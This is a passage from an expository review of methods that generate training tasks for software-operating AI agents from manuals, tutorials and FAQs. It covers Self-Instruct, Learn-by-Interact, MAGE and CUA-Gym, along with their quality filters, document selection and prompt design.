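# Generating Training Tasks for AI Agents from Software Documentation, and Controlling Their Quality

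## What the method is and where it came from

Some language models can operate software. In an image editor, for example, such a model looks at a screenshot, chooses a key to press, looks at the new screenshot, and repeats this until it has done what the user asked. To learn this, it needs many example tasks, which people are slow to write. A faster way is to generate them from the software's documentation. A language model reads a page of a manual, a tutorial or a list of frequently asked questions and proposes tasks a user might want done. A model then attempts these tasks in the real program, and the records of its attempts become training data after some checking and often some rewriting. The idea of letting a model write its own training tasks comes from Self-Instruct, a 2022 method unrelated to operating software.

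### A task and its record

An *agent* is a language model that acts in software step by step and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. The software is its *environment*, which can be a website, a desktop program, or a set of functions that the model can call by name. A *task* is the goal the agent is given, and the *instruction* is the sentence that states it. A *rollout* is one run of an agent on one task, and a *trajectory* is the full record of what the agent saw and did during that run.

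Su, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learn-by-interact*, give a conveniently short example from GIMP, a free image editor. The user asks for a new layer with the name "Square". The agent receives a screenshot of GIMP and presses Shift+Ctrl+N, the shortcut for a new layer. A second screenshot comes back, and the agent types "Square" as the layer's name. After a third screenshot it clicks OK at a particular pixel, and a fourth shows the result. That makes three actions and four observations:

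$$T = (o_0, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, a_3, o_3)$$

Each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ is an action. The agent chooses action $a_i$ using the instruction and everything in the record up to $o_{i-1}$. The run ends when the agent issues a stop action or reaches its step limit. Some agents observe the screen as a picture, while others read an accessibility tree, which is a text listing of the buttons, labels and menus on the screen.

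The instruction contains very little of this. The sentence about the layer leaves out both the shortcut and the OK button, so an agent that has never used GIMP has to find them.

### Why trajectories are scarce

The web has plenty of writing about GIMP but almost no trajectories, because people who write tutorials don't save the screen before and after every click, with coordinates. Training data for coding is slightly easier to find, since public repositories contain the programs themselves, but *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a coding agent, still describes the open-source supply as sparse and noisy for training agents. A usable example needs an environment in which it runs and feedback on whether it worked, and most public code has neither.

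So people have to make the records, which Su and colleagues say is expensive because the trajectories are long and the annotator has to know the software. In one of their examples, a user of Airbyte, a tool for moving data between systems, wants a transfer to run at 18:00 every day. The job takes ten actions, including typing `0 0 18 * * ?`, a schedule in a notation that most people have never seen.

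Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, report that the OpenCUA project, which trains agents to use desktop computers, employed 634 annotators and collected about 22,000 tasks in six months, or roughly 35 per person. OpenCUA's results show that *FABRIC* (2025), which proposes a framework for generating such data, overstates the difficulty when it calls manual collection at scale infeasible. The main problem is that collection must be repeated for each application, because each has its own menus and functions. An agent that has learned a spreadsheet program from human demonstrations needs a new batch for the next program.

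An agent has trouble learning by trial and error without examples. Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for success and adjusts itself accordingly, needs some successes to start from. In desktop software, the function an agent needs may be three menus deep, and an untrained agent rarely finds it by chance. Wang, Luo and colleagues add in *Beyond Scaling*, a survey of how agents can learn from less data, that practice in real environments is also expensive and risky.

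Generated data looks cheap by comparison. Yoon and colleagues cite AgentTrek, a system that works from web tutorials and produced about 10,400 verified trajectories for an estimated $5,727 in model fees, or 55 cents each. They note that the two projects collected data on different scales. The 55 cents buys a trajectory that a model approved and that perhaps no person ever looked at.

### Self-Instruct

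In 2022 the data in short supply was simpler, consisting of instructions paired with written answers. Raw GPT-3, the large model OpenAI released in 2020, could continue a text but could barely follow a request. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) proposed having this raw model write both the requests and the answers, then training it on them.

They began with a pool of 175 seed tasks, which they and their labmates wrote by hand, each with one worked example. To generate new tasks, they drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated by the model in earlier rounds. The prompt asked for a series of tasks, listed the eight as Task 1 to Task 8, and ended with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continued the list until it stopped by itself, reached the length limit or got to Task 16. They included the two generated instructions so that new tasks would vary more from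 the ones people had written.

Instructions alone can't be used for training, so the next step was to produce *instances*, each made up of an input (where the task needs one) and the correct output. For most tasks, GPT-3 wrote the input first and then the output. This order worked poorly for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, the model tended to write sentences without any. For classification tasks, the model instead listed the possible labels first and then wrote an input to fit each one. A separate prompt, with 12 classification tasks and 19 others as examples, was used beforehand to identify which instructions were classification tasks.

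Wang and colleagues then filtered the results. They kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already in the pool was below 0.7. They also discarded instructions containing words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", because a text model usually cannot handle them. This was a crude early version of the feasibility checks that agent data need. They removed duplicate instances and instances that gave different outputs for the same input, and they used rules of thumb to catch unusually long or short instructions and outputs that just repeated the input. They added the remaining tasks to the pool and repeated the process.

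ROUGE-L measures how much of two texts' wording coincides in order. It takes the longest common subsequence, the longest run of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that subsequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, then $L/m$ and $L/n$ are the shares of each text that it covers, and the usual score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

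Suppose the pool contains "Add a new layer and name it Square" (8 words) and the model generates "Add a new text layer and name it Title" (9 words). Their longest common subsequence, "Add a new layer and name it", has 7 words, so the score is 14/17, or 0.82, and the filter rejects the new task. If the model instead generates "Make another layer called Square" (5 words), only "layer" and "Square" match, so the score is 4/13, or 0.31, and the filter accepts it.

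Both decisions are wrong if the goal is a variety of tasks. The rejected instruction would have taught an agent something new, because GIMP's text layers come from a different tool, while the accepted one only rewords the old task. ROUGE-L takes little compute and catches near-copies, but it doesn't measure what an instruction would require someone to do.

Run to the end, the procedure gave 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, for about $600 in fees.

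To check the quality of the data generated for *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang and colleagues drew 200 instructions at random, with one instance each, and one of them marked the examples. 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% of the inputs suited their instruction, and 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. Only 54% of the examples were valid in all three respects. They cite the same result in the README of their code release, warning users that 46% of the data points may have problems. With a sample of 200, the margin of error on the 54% is about seven percentage points either way, and because only one person marked the examples, it is unknown how far a second marker would have agreed.

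In one failed example, GPT-3 responded to the instruction "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python that return a salary. Another task asked which of several job candidates had the highest salary, but its input was six lists of consecutive integers. Most of the errors were in the answers, and no filter in the pipeline checked whether answers were correct.

Training on this material still improved the model. On 119 language tasks that GPT-3 had not trained on, its ROUGE-L score (here measuring its answers against reference answers) rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with private user data and human labels, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues think that even the faulty examples helped, since most had the right format or were partly correct. This is plausible for a model whose main defect was that it kept generating text after it had answered.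 But the errors did limit the gains. When the researchers had a better model rewrite all the outputs and trained GPT-3 on the corrected set, it scored 10% higher than the version trained on the uncorrected set.

The authors trained GPT-3 on subsets of the data of different sizes and had people rate its answers to 252 new practical instructions. Ratings rose with the amount of data but barely improved after about 16,000 instructions, less than a third of the set. On the more academic test tasks, performance levelled off after hundreds of instructions. The experiment does not show whether the later instructions were repetitive or too noisy, or whether GPT-3 had already learned what this sort of training could teach it.

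GPT-3 is many generations out of date, so 54% is a poor estimate of what a 2026 model would produce. The Self-Instruct recipe is also dated. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a method for building practice environments for command-line agents, groups it with fixed recipes that prompt in the same way for every seed, whether the agent in training needs something harder, easier or different. GPT-3 was much better at thinking of tasks than at doing them, and this gap, 92% against 58%, is the part of the result most worth remembering.

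### When the answer is a chain of actions

That gap gets worse with agents. Anyone who reads the question about the salary and then the Python can see the problem. An agent's answer is harder to check because it is a series of actions in a running program, and each action depends on how the program responded to the one before. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that the generator now has to produce a whole trajectory instead of a single instruction and response.

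Su and colleagues describe one such attempt, in which the agent was told to upload CSV data (a plain-text table) from Google Drive to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The agent opened a dataset, pressed the button for a new table and opened the list of possible sources. At the fourth action it picked Google Cloud Storage instead of Drive. Over the next nine actions it browsed for a file, selected it, named the table, set its type and pressed the button to create it. The wrong click makes the attempt a false example of how to upload from Drive, but the other actions look competent, and a reader who skimmed the list could easily approve it.

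Agents are more likely to fail on longer tasks. If an agent gets each action right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will complete thirteen actions without error only about half the time. Real agents sometimes recover, so this estimate is too pessimistic, but a model that is good at single steps can still produce a dataset with many failures.

Other failures cannot be found by reading the instruction, however carefully, because the problem is a mismatch between the text and the actual program. The file that the instruction mentions may not exist on this machine, the user's account may lack a permission, or the button may have moved in the last update. Yoon and colleagues list software versions, user settings and access rights among the reasons why a manual and the actual screen can differ. Only an attempt in the real environment will reveal these failures, which is why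 agent data cost more to generate than Self-Instruct's data did, even with no people involved.

The start of the pipeline also changes, with a document replacing the seed pool. Self-Instruct began with 175 examples and drew everything after that from GPT-3's general knowledge of what people ask for. This is not enough for software, because a model's knowledge of a program may be poor or out of date. In Learn-by-Interact, the system that Su and colleagues built, the prompt is little more than the text of a tutorial or help page, followed by a request for three tasks that users frequently perform. Su and colleagues call this step self-instruct, but it only loosely resembles the original, because their pseudocode has no growing pool and no similarity threshold. It goes through the documents one at a time, and most of the variety comes from the documents, although the paper also mentions feeding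 good examples back into the prompts.

Su and colleagues reason that experts write documentation to address common concerns, so tasks drawn from it should cover what users commonly want and leave out what is unreasonable. This is a reasonable assumption but not a certain one, because a manual covers what its writers decided to explain, and Su and colleagues admit that the documents for some software will be incomplete or missing. Drawing tasks from documentation is at least relevant to a weakness that Wang and colleagues suspected in their own method, that it would help least with uncommon tasks.

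Researchers used help pages in machine learning long before this method. Branavan and colleagues (2009) used reinforcement learning to turn Windows troubleshooting instructions into actions on a computer, and Li and colleagues (2020) tested a model on matching the steps in help pages for Google's Pixel phones to taps on the screen. In both studies, the help page supplied the instructions to follow, whereas the newer systems use it to generate new instructions.

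Writing the instruction first and then having an agent attempt it is called *task-first generation*. In *trajectory-first generation*, the agent acts first, perhaps by clicking around the program with no goal, and a model then writes an instruction that those actions fulfil. *AutoTailor* (2026), a study of which skills a web agent should keep as ready-made tools, treats task-first as the conventional order and cites OS-Genesis as a system that reverses it. A task based on a help page has a good chance of being something a person would want, but the agent may fail at it. Starting from a finished trajectory guarantees that the task is possible, because the agent has already done it, but its actions may have been pointless.

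### Learn-by-Interact and MAGE

Two systems deserve a closer look, because their authors published most of the details and because they deal with failed attempts in opposite ways.

Researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong released Learn-by-Interact in January 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, both wrote the tasks and attempted them. Agents then did badly on the standard tests, so Su and colleagues expected many attempts not to match their instructions. They therefore designed the system so that a model rewrites the instruction to match what the agent did, both for the whole trajectory and for parts of it. They call this step *backward construction*. In the BigQuery case, the agent had linked a file from Google Cloud Storage, so the instruction was rewritten to describe that task. Two models then check the results, and the examples that pass can be used as demonstrations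 in an agent's prompt or as training data. The researchers tested the demonstrations in software repair, web browsing, desktop applications and data engineering, but they tested training only in web browsing and desktop applications.

MAGE, from Korea University and Hanyang University, is much newer (October 2026). Yoon and colleagues wanted to adapt small agents, of seven and eight billion parameters, to one application at a time: three LibreOffice programs, GIMP, the code editor VS Code and the workplace chat service Slack. For each section of the manual that MAGE keeps, a larger model, GPT-5.4, writes up to two tasks. Each comes with a step-by-step plan and, where necessary, a setup task that first puts the program into the right state, for instance by typing numbers into a spreadsheet that the main task will format. The small agent tries every task several times with access to the plan.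 MAGE does not rewrite the instruction afterwards. GPT-5.4 judges from the last five screenshots whether the agent succeeded, and reinforcement learning uses both the failures and the successes. MAGE also consults the manual when the trained agent works on a new task, which makes it harder to tell how much of any improvement is due to the generated data.

### The parts of an example and the measures of its quality

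A 2026 survey, *What Makes Good Agentic Data?*, offers a description that fits all of these systems despite their differences. It treats every example as a combination $(E, q, \tau, v)$ of an environment, a task, an interaction (or trajectory) and, optionally, a verifier. A second survey, *Scaling LLM Agent Learning with Data Synthesis*, divides the field in nearly the same way, into tasks, trajectories, feedback and environments, so the scheme is probably not just one group's preference.

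For the GIMP example, $E$ is GIMP in its starting state, $q$ is the request for a layer named "Square", and $\tau$ is the record of three actions and four screenshots. The verifier $v$ could be a short program that opens the image and looks for a layer with that name. A program that checks the final state of the environment is an *executable verifier*. OSWorld, a widely used test of desktop agents, has a hand-written one for each task. Newly generated tasks have no such program, so generated data usually rely on a *judge model*, a language model that receives all or part of the trajectory and judges whether the agent fulfilled the instruction. MAGE sends its five screenshots to such a judge.

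The survey then gives three measures of quality: accuracy, complexity and divErsity (ACE). Accuracy comes first, and an example must meet it to be included. An example is accurate if it is grounded in the environment and its parts agree with one another. Most faults in documentation-based data are failures of accuracy. If GIMP has just opened with no image, an instruction to rename the layer "Square" is an *infeasible task* because there is no such layer. An instruction to save the layer to the user's GIMP cloud account is an *invented task* because it relies on something that neither the manual nor the program supports. The BigQuery trajectory is a *mismatch* because the task was sensible but the agent did something else.

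In the survey's sense, complexity is always relative to a particular learner, so a perfectly accurate example can be useful to one agent and worthless to another. Adding a layer in GIMP is far too easy to teach a leading model of late 2026 anything, but it may be about right for a small agent that has never used the program. MAGE's training also depends on the learner in this way, because it compares several attempts at the same task. If the agent fails every time, all the rewards are zero, so there is nothing to compare and the training step drops the task.

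Diversity is a property of the whole set of tasks. A thousand accurate tasks of suitable difficulty about layers would still not teach an agent to use GIMP's filters. The survey judges diversity by redundancy and by *coverage*, the share of the software's functions, and of what users want from it, that the tasks exercise. A ROUGE-L threshold can measure only surface variation, and the survey describes the field as moving beyond that standard of diversity.

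Representing what users would ask for is the harder part of coverage. A task can be consistent, suitably difficult and different from the other tasks, yet still be one that no user would bring to the program. Repeated generation or filtering can gradually shift a whole task set toward such tasks. This fault is called *drift*, and it can occur even when no individual task is bad.

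## Choosing and preparing the documents

The documents a model reads largely determine which tasks it will propose. A model that reads only GIMP's page on layers will write tasks about layers. The documents for a training set should therefore together cover most of what the software does and most of what people want from it, and no single kind of document covers both well.

### What each kind of document offers

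Official manuals are the best source for functions. A manual usually covers a program menu by menu, so it includes commands that few users ever look for. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on an open-weight agent for desktop software, starts its inventory of what each program can do from the application's documentation and adds new behaviours as they appear in the training instructions. According to the report, training tasks should reflect what people do on a computer and also cover everything the agent may have to operate, but these aims conflict. Its everyday tasks come mostly from other sources, including datasets of real users' activity and real working files.

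Manuals rarely name a particular object to use a function on. *Large Action Models* (2024), which describes building an agent for Windows, gives the example "highlight text in document", which an agent can't carry out without knowing which text and which document. The paper's method matches each task to one of several prepared Word files, then has GPT-4 rewrite the task to refer to something in that file.

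A tutorial takes one job from start to finish, so it shows which steps belong together and in what order. But tutorials exist only for jobs that somebody thought worth writing up. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched Google with each of 360 OSWorld task instructions. When a result covered the task, an annotator followed it to check that it worked. They found a verified tutorial for 110 tasks, or 31%. This probably understates tutorials' coverage of everyday computer use, because some OSWorld tasks combine jobs that separate tutorials explain. They found no tutorials for 169 tasks in scientific software, so official documentation may be the only source for specialist software.

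FAQs and help-centre articles are good evidence of demand because they start from problems that users have had. But they contain little about functions that cause no trouble, and many of their answers are explanations or policies that give an agent nothing to do. Search logs reflect what people want even more closely. To fill gaps in the formal documentation, *Large Action Models* uses a 1% sample of a year's Bing queries that mentioned programs such as Word and Excel. Queries often lack context, so GPT-4o expanded them into full requests, partly by guessing what the person wanted. Most research groups don't have a search engine's logs to sample.

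For OSWorld, Su and colleagues collected 7,362 documents, including GIMP's tutorials, the LibreOffice guides to Calc and Writer, and the support pages for Chrome and the mail program Thunderbird. Their list has no guide to Impress, LibreOffice's slide program, although OSWorld tests it. They report only 1,125 raw trajectories for OSWorld, so more than four in five of the documents produced no trajectory. Running an agent takes far more resources than collecting pages, so it matters which pages reach the model that writes the tasks.

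### Documents or the software alone

A developer could also skip the documents and have a model propose tasks from the software itself. Su and colleagues argue that documents reflect common needs, and that without them it takes a lot of prompt engineering to keep a model's proposals varied. They compared the two approaches on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. They generated 10,000 examples from documents and 10,000 from the environment alone, otherwise using the same procedure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then worked on the WebArena tasks with up to ten relevant examples in its prompt at each step.

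| Examples to draw on | Success, tasks from the environment alone | Success, tasks from documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 5,000 | 37.3% | 43.2% |
| 10,000 | 39.6% | 48.0% |

The document-based examples added 12.2 points and the others 3.8. Half of the document-based set did better than the whole of the other set.

This is a big difference, but it comes from one model on one benchmark. The examples were in the prompt, so we can't tell from this result what training on them would do. The version without documents may also have been a weak baseline. Su and colleagues describe it only as sampling tasks from a model based on the given environment, and mention no systematic exploration. If the model saw little more than a site's front page, it couldn't have proposed many tasks involving the pages behind it.

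The experiment also doesn't show why the documents helped. Backward construction had rewritten the instructions in both sets to match what the agent did, so the wording of the original tasks can't explain much. Perhaps the documents led the agent to more useful parts of the sites, or to a wider range of them.

The software itself can be a good source of tasks if a model explores it thoroughly. Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues (2025) found this with a system called AutoPlay, described in *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration*. A model explores each app over repeated sessions, keeping notes on where it has been, and a task generator then works from the record of these sessions. For comparison, they wrote detailed descriptions of the same Android apps by hand and had a model generate tasks from those. The same agent completed 46.0% of the exploration-based tasks and 21.3%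 of the description-based ones, which often referred to things that weren't in the app. A small model trained on the successful attempts at exploration-based tasks scored 38.2% on AndroidWorld, a test on phone apps, compared with 28.8% for one trained on the description-based successes.

The larger number of successes to train on may explain part of that gap. It can't explain all of it, because a third method, which strung together short subtasks, had an even higher completion rate (56.4%) but produced a worse agent (21.6%). That method's tasks were easier and less varied.

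The hand-written descriptions were not manuals, so this result doesn't contradict the one on WebArena. Neither study made the comparison a developer would most like to see, between a real manual and thorough exploration. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine documentation with exploration in *OS-Helix*. Their task-writing agent receives a tutorial, the starting screenshot and the exact file paths, then explores the program by opening, clicking and scrolling before it proposes any tasks. This seems sensible, since a tutorial gives some idea of what people want to do and exploration shows which features the program has for doing it.

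### Preparing a manual

Documentation from the web must first be cleaned. *DocOS* (2026), a set of agent tasks built around official documentation, uses a script to retrieve and clean each application's pages. *Large Action Models* drops outdated and inaccessible pages, converts the rest from HTML to a plain-text format, and discards entries that are not in English, are unusually short or long, or cover irrelevant topics such as smartphones.

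For MAGE, Yoon and colleagues then split each manual into sections. They divided PDFs, such as LibreOffice's guides, by their tables of contents, and web documentation, such as GIMP's, at its HTML headings. Each section tends to cover one function, which suits a prompt for only one or two tasks.

Next, the researchers removed sections that were unlikely to give a self-contained task: introductions, overviews of the application, notes on version updates, and sections on file sharing or on anything that needs outside resources or another application. For Slack, they also excluded features that an administrator of a free workspace cannot use. GPT-5.4 wrote tasks from the remaining sections, and the researchers kept only a sample of these so that the number stayed manageable.

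| Program | Documentation | Sections | Tasks | Tasks per 100 sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calc | Guide 7.1 (2021) | 536 | 228 | 43 |
| Impress | Guide 7.6 (2023) | 107 | 102 | 95 |
| Writer | Guide 7.3 (2022) | 537 | 105 | 20 |
| GIMP | Online manual, 3.2 | 1,870 | 100 | 5 |
| VS Code | Website | 1,636 | 260 | 16 |
| Slack | Help Center | 2,045 | 60 | 3 |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, varies widely. The counts are not enough to determine how much of the variation comes from the exclusions, from sections that gave the model nothing to work with, or from the final sampling. In any case, 100 tasks can represent at most 100 of GIMP's 1,870 sections.

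The exclusions make the tasks easier to run but less realistic. They remove file sharing and connections to other services, which are part of why people use Slack.

### Screening larger collections

A few exclusion rules are enough for six manuals. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MidTool*, had a harder problem, because they wanted text about software tools from general crawls of web pages and PDFs, most of which are about something else. Their filter has four stages:

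1. A lenient first pass looks for software-development terms and for web addresses typical of documentation, and gives extra weight to anything that resembles code.
2. fastText, a small and very fast text classifier, separates useful technical material from the rest. Jiang and colleagues trained it on documents that a language model had labelled, and set stricter thresholds for PDFs, where text extraction is less reliable.
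3. Quality checks remove documents that are too short, too full of symbols or mostly raw code, or whose language is uncertain. PDFs also have to pass a check on how well the software recognised the printed text.
4. MinHash, a method that compares documents by short numerical fingerprints, finds near-duplicates for removal.

For well-regarded code repositories they used a simpler rule, keeping only folders with names like "docs", "examples", "tutorials" or "cookbook".

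A document can pass all these checks and still be useless for generating tasks, so Jiang and colleagues had a much larger model score each document and record what it contained, such as a workflow, a command or a description of a tool's inputs. Documents with low scores stayed in the training corpus as plain text. In the finished corpus, 36% of the web documents and 31% of the PDFs have no generated examples attached.

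Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, screened general web text for procedures. In the first step of their pipeline, GEM, a model decides whether a passage contains multi-step operations involving an app, a website, a computer or some other machine. About 14% of roughly 250,000 randomly chosen passages contained such operations. The prompt's definition of machines includes robots and elevators, so the share that concerns ordinary software is presumably smaller.

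GEM also used wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, as a source. On a test of multi-turn function calling, a model trained on the wikiHow data scored 28.5%, and one trained on data from filtered web text scored 28.4%. On a test of customer-service tasks, the model trained on web text did slightly better. So a good filter may make up for an unpromising source. This is weaker evidence for desktop agents, because a task for a real program such as GIMP can only use features the program has. GEM generates the tools as well as the conversations, so its procedures only have to be plausible.

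Neither filter checks whether a procedure still works in the current version of the software.

### Substitute, old and incomplete documents

When software has no documentation, a similar product's can sometimes be used instead. OneStopMarket, a test shop in WebArena, has no help pages, so Su and colleagues used Amazon's. They reason that customers of any online shop search for products, change orders and check deliveries. This is fair for common tasks, but Amazon also has services that a small test shop lacks, and pages about those will lead to infeasible tasks.

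Another of their experiments gives some idea of how much data from some sites can help on another. They held out WebArena's content management system, which site owners use to edit pages and products, and used only examples from the other sites. Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter model, scored 3.3% on the held-out system before training, 12.6% after training on the other sites' examples, and 17.6% after training on a set of the same size that included the system itself. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without examples from the target site. Claude, given the examples in its prompt, scored 26.0%, 28.3% and 29.2% in the corresponding conditions. The experiment varied the sites, not the documents, so it only indirectly supports using Amazon's pages.

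An old or partial manual is a more common problem than a missing one. Yoon and colleagues tested both conditions on Calc. With the full 2021 manual, MAGE completed 34.0% of the tasks. With the 2010 manual, written for LibreOffice 3.3, it completed 25.5%. With a random 75%, 50% or 25% of the 2021 manual's sections, it completed 25.5%, 21.3% and 17.0%, respectively. With no manual and no plan, the agent completed 14.9%.

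These figures come from changing only the manual that MAGE consulted at run time, when it looked up relevant sections and planned each new task. The agent had already trained on tasks generated from the 2021 edition, so the test doesn't measure the effect of generating training tasks from an old or partial manual.

The numbers are also rough, because there are only 47 Calc tasks and every figure comes from a single run except the 34.0%, which is an average of five. The difference between a quarter of the manual and no manual is one task. In a companion test, five sections picked at random gave 27.7%, while the sections ranked sixth to tenth for relevance gave 14.9%. Random sections should not beat moderately relevant ones, so even a gap of several tasks may be due to chance.

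Old manuals may do less harm in task generation than at run time. A manual from 2010 can still suggest the task of hiding columns, even if the menu has since moved. Features that were added later, or whose section is missing, would produce no tasks. In MAGE, however, the manual also supplies the step-by-step plan that guides the agent's practice attempts, so outdated steps could still waste some of them.

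## Prompting a model to write tasks from a page

The next step is to show each remaining page to a language model and ask it for tasks. Learn-by-Interact asks in one sentence, while MAGE gives the model twelve rules. This is probably because only Learn-by-Interact rewrites the task instructions afterwards, so its first versions can be careless.

### One line or twelve rules

Su and colleagues' prompt contains the document, a request for "3 tasks that users frequently perform", and an output format. The wording is the same for tutorials, manuals and FAQs, and it doesn't describe the starting screen, the files on the machine or what the agent can do. One generated task was to upload CSV data from Google Drive to BigQuery. A user might well want this, but the instruction doesn't name the file, the dataset or the new table. The agent had to choose these itself, and it opened a dataset called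 "demo" and named the table "test".

Yoon and colleagues give the model the program's name, the text of one manual section and the section's images. A few of their rules only set the output format so that code can parse it. The rest address ways a task can go wrong.

Every task must change something visible on the screen, for example by formatting text or hiding columns. The model may not propose tasks that only open a menu, look for a feature, explore the interface or save a file. MAGE's judge model works from screenshots, in which a saved file looks much like an unsaved one. The rule seems to work. The researchers inspected 150 tasks for the three LibreOffice programs and found that screenshots would be enough to judge every one. However, the rule excludes tasks about saving, even though real users save files all the time.

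Each task must also start from a newly opened program with a blank or default document. Otherwise, a model given a page on pivot tables is likely to write a task that calls for a pivot table of sales figures that don't exist.

Another rule bans free choices, such as "choose any color". Such instructions make it hard for a judge to decide whether the agent did the right thing. They would also interfere with MAGE's training, which compares several attempts at one task. If the instruction leaves the colour, font and position open, the agent is not really attempting the same task each time.

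To prevent invented tasks, Yoon and colleagues forbid the model to use features that the section doesn't mention or interface details that neither its text nor its images show. Where the text and an image conflict, the model must follow the text. Because these rules rely only on the manual, they don't exclude tasks that use a feature it describes but the installed version of the program lacks.

Finally, the model may write at most two tasks, or none if the section is irrelevant. Learn-by-Interact always asks for three, so a model that complies has to make something up when the page is about, say, licence terms.

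A model can still break the rules it is given. The researchers judged 16% of the 150 tasks infeasible, mainly because of ambiguous wording or missing files and objects. The rules were supposed to prevent both problems.

### Setup tasks and main tasks

Most spreadsheet functions need data, so starting from a blank document is a problem. The usual solution is to prepare a file for each task in advance. In MAGE, the agent instead creates the data in a *setup task*, then applies the function from the manual in the *main task*. For a section on charts, the setup task might be to enter six months of sales figures, and the main task to turn them into a column chart.

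The rules separate setup from the main task, whose steps may not include typing initial values or creating tables. The setup steps must spell out the data in words, because the agent won't have the manual's pictures. The agent attempts the setup first and moves on to the main task only if the judge approves the result. No prepared files are needed, because the program always starts in the same state and the text of the setup task describes everything else.

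Of MAGE's 855 tasks for six programs, 546 (64%) came with a setup task. The share was 85% in Calc but 35% in Impress, perhaps because an agent can do more with an empty slide than with an empty spreadsheet. The setup tasks also serve as training tasks, so the agent practices routine work such as filling in cells.

One drawback is that the agent can't attempt the main task if the setup fails. Yoon and colleagues' 30 test tasks for Slack use the same split. Their adapted version of UI-TARS, one of the two small agents they trained, completed 57% of the 18 tasks that had no setup. Its success rate on the other 12, calculated from their averages, was 38%, although those tasks may have been harder anyway. The other drawback is that an agent can only create simple material during setup. It can fill a dozen cells, but it can't produce a photograph to retouch or a year of company accounts, so many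 of the tasks will use toy data.

*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates the files instead. It produces training tasks for desktop programs and for imitations of well-known web applications. Along with each instruction, a model writes a "context" of at least 300 characters, listing the required files and their contents, the correct outcome, and any conditions a user wouldn't think to mention. A second model writes a script that creates the files. The second model is told to make the content realistic, such as spreadsheets with several sheets and at least ten rows, and not to use placeholders like "Lorem ipsum".

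The resulting tasks are closer to real work than MAGE's toy data, but producing them requires more infrastructure. Building and checking one accepted task uses two virtual machines for about 45 minutes.

### One passage, two prompts

The passage below, and the tasks that follow it, are inventions for illustration:

> To hide a column, right-click its letter at the top of the sheet and choose Hide Columns. Formulas can still use the values in a hidden column. To bring the column back, select the columns on either side of it, right-click and choose Show Columns. Hidden columns do not appear in print.

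The one-line prompt might yield the first three tasks in this table, and MAGE's prompt the last two.

| Prompt | Possible task | What is right | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | Hide the salary column before sharing a spreadsheet | People do need this | The new sheet has no salary column |
| One line | Unhide the columns you hid earlier | It is a common problem | Nothing is hidden yet |
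| One line | Print a sheet without its hidden columns | It follows from the passage | The machine may have no printer, and the screen would barely change |
| MAGE | Main: Hide column B (no setup) | It is possible, has one correct result, and is visible because the letters jump from A to C | Nobody needs to hide an empty column |
| MAGE | Setup: Type "Name", "Salary" and "Office" in A1 to C1, then hide column B. Main: Show column B again | It practises the less obvious half of the passage, and "Salary" reappears on the screen | It depends on the setup, which already uses the function that the section teaches |

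The first three tasks sound like requests a real user would make, but an agent starting from a blank sheet can't do them as written. It can do the last two, but nobody would ask for them. Learn-by-Interact might still get a usable training example from the salary task. If the agent typed in a salary column and then hid it, the method would rewrite the instruction to describe those actions.

### Goals and methods

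A model that writes tasks from a manual tends to copy the manual's instructions. For the passage above, it might write "Right-click the letter B and choose Hide Columns." An agent can follow this without knowing anything about hidden columns, so training on such tasks probably teaches it more about following directions than about finding functions. Users also need an agent less when they already know where a command is.

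Users tend to state a goal and leave out details. A model that imitates them too freely will write a task like "Tidy up the staff sheet," and no judge could say with confidence whether an agent had completed it.

An instruction can avoid both faults by stating the result exactly and leaving out the method. In CUA-Gym's task-writing prompt, Wang and colleagues tell the model to "instruct the GOAL, not the METHOD". They also ask for a tone "like a real user request, not a tutorial step", and for a mixture of commands, questions and statements of need. Their examples of bad instructions include "Format the spreadsheet nicely", which is too vague, and "Use the DSUM function to calculate total sales", which specifies the method.

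One of CUA-Gym's tasks, set in an imitation of the shop software Shopify, shows the kind of request wanted. It is precise about the goal but doesn't mention a page, a field or a button. The user asks for a "vendor consolidation" and names two old vendors and the new one that should replace them. The user also gives a sentence to add to the affected product descriptions and asks the agent not to touch other vendors' products. An agent trained on CUA-Gym's data completed the task in 19 turns.

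Details that would sound unnatural in a request can go into the context, where the setup script and the checking program can use them. CUA-Gym also has several models review each finished task, and they can propose a new instruction if the old one reveals too much of the process. They can't change the files or the checking program, so they must reject a task if either is faulty.

This seems to work only partly, judging by the finished instructions. Their median length is 41 words and their mean is 54, probably more than most people would type. The most common first verb is "open", in 4,585 of the 32,112 tasks, and opening a file is a step rather than a goal. Another 906 begin with "use", which may introduce a method but can also introduce a file or data.

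A model can also only partly separate the goal from the method. One of the prompt's good examples is "Freeze the top two rows and first column so they stay visible while scrolling". This is exact and gives a reason, but "freeze" is also the name of the command. An instruction that states only the goal would be "Make sure nobody sees the salaries when I present this sheet." An agent could do that by hiding the column, moving it to another sheet or deleting it, and whoever writes the checker must decide which to accept. Results are harder to check when the instruction leaves more freedom, so any system that needs automatic checks will tend towards instructions that name the command.

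It is unclear how much the wording matters for training. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues vary the amount of data and the number of environments, but not the style of the instructions.

### Personas and sample requests

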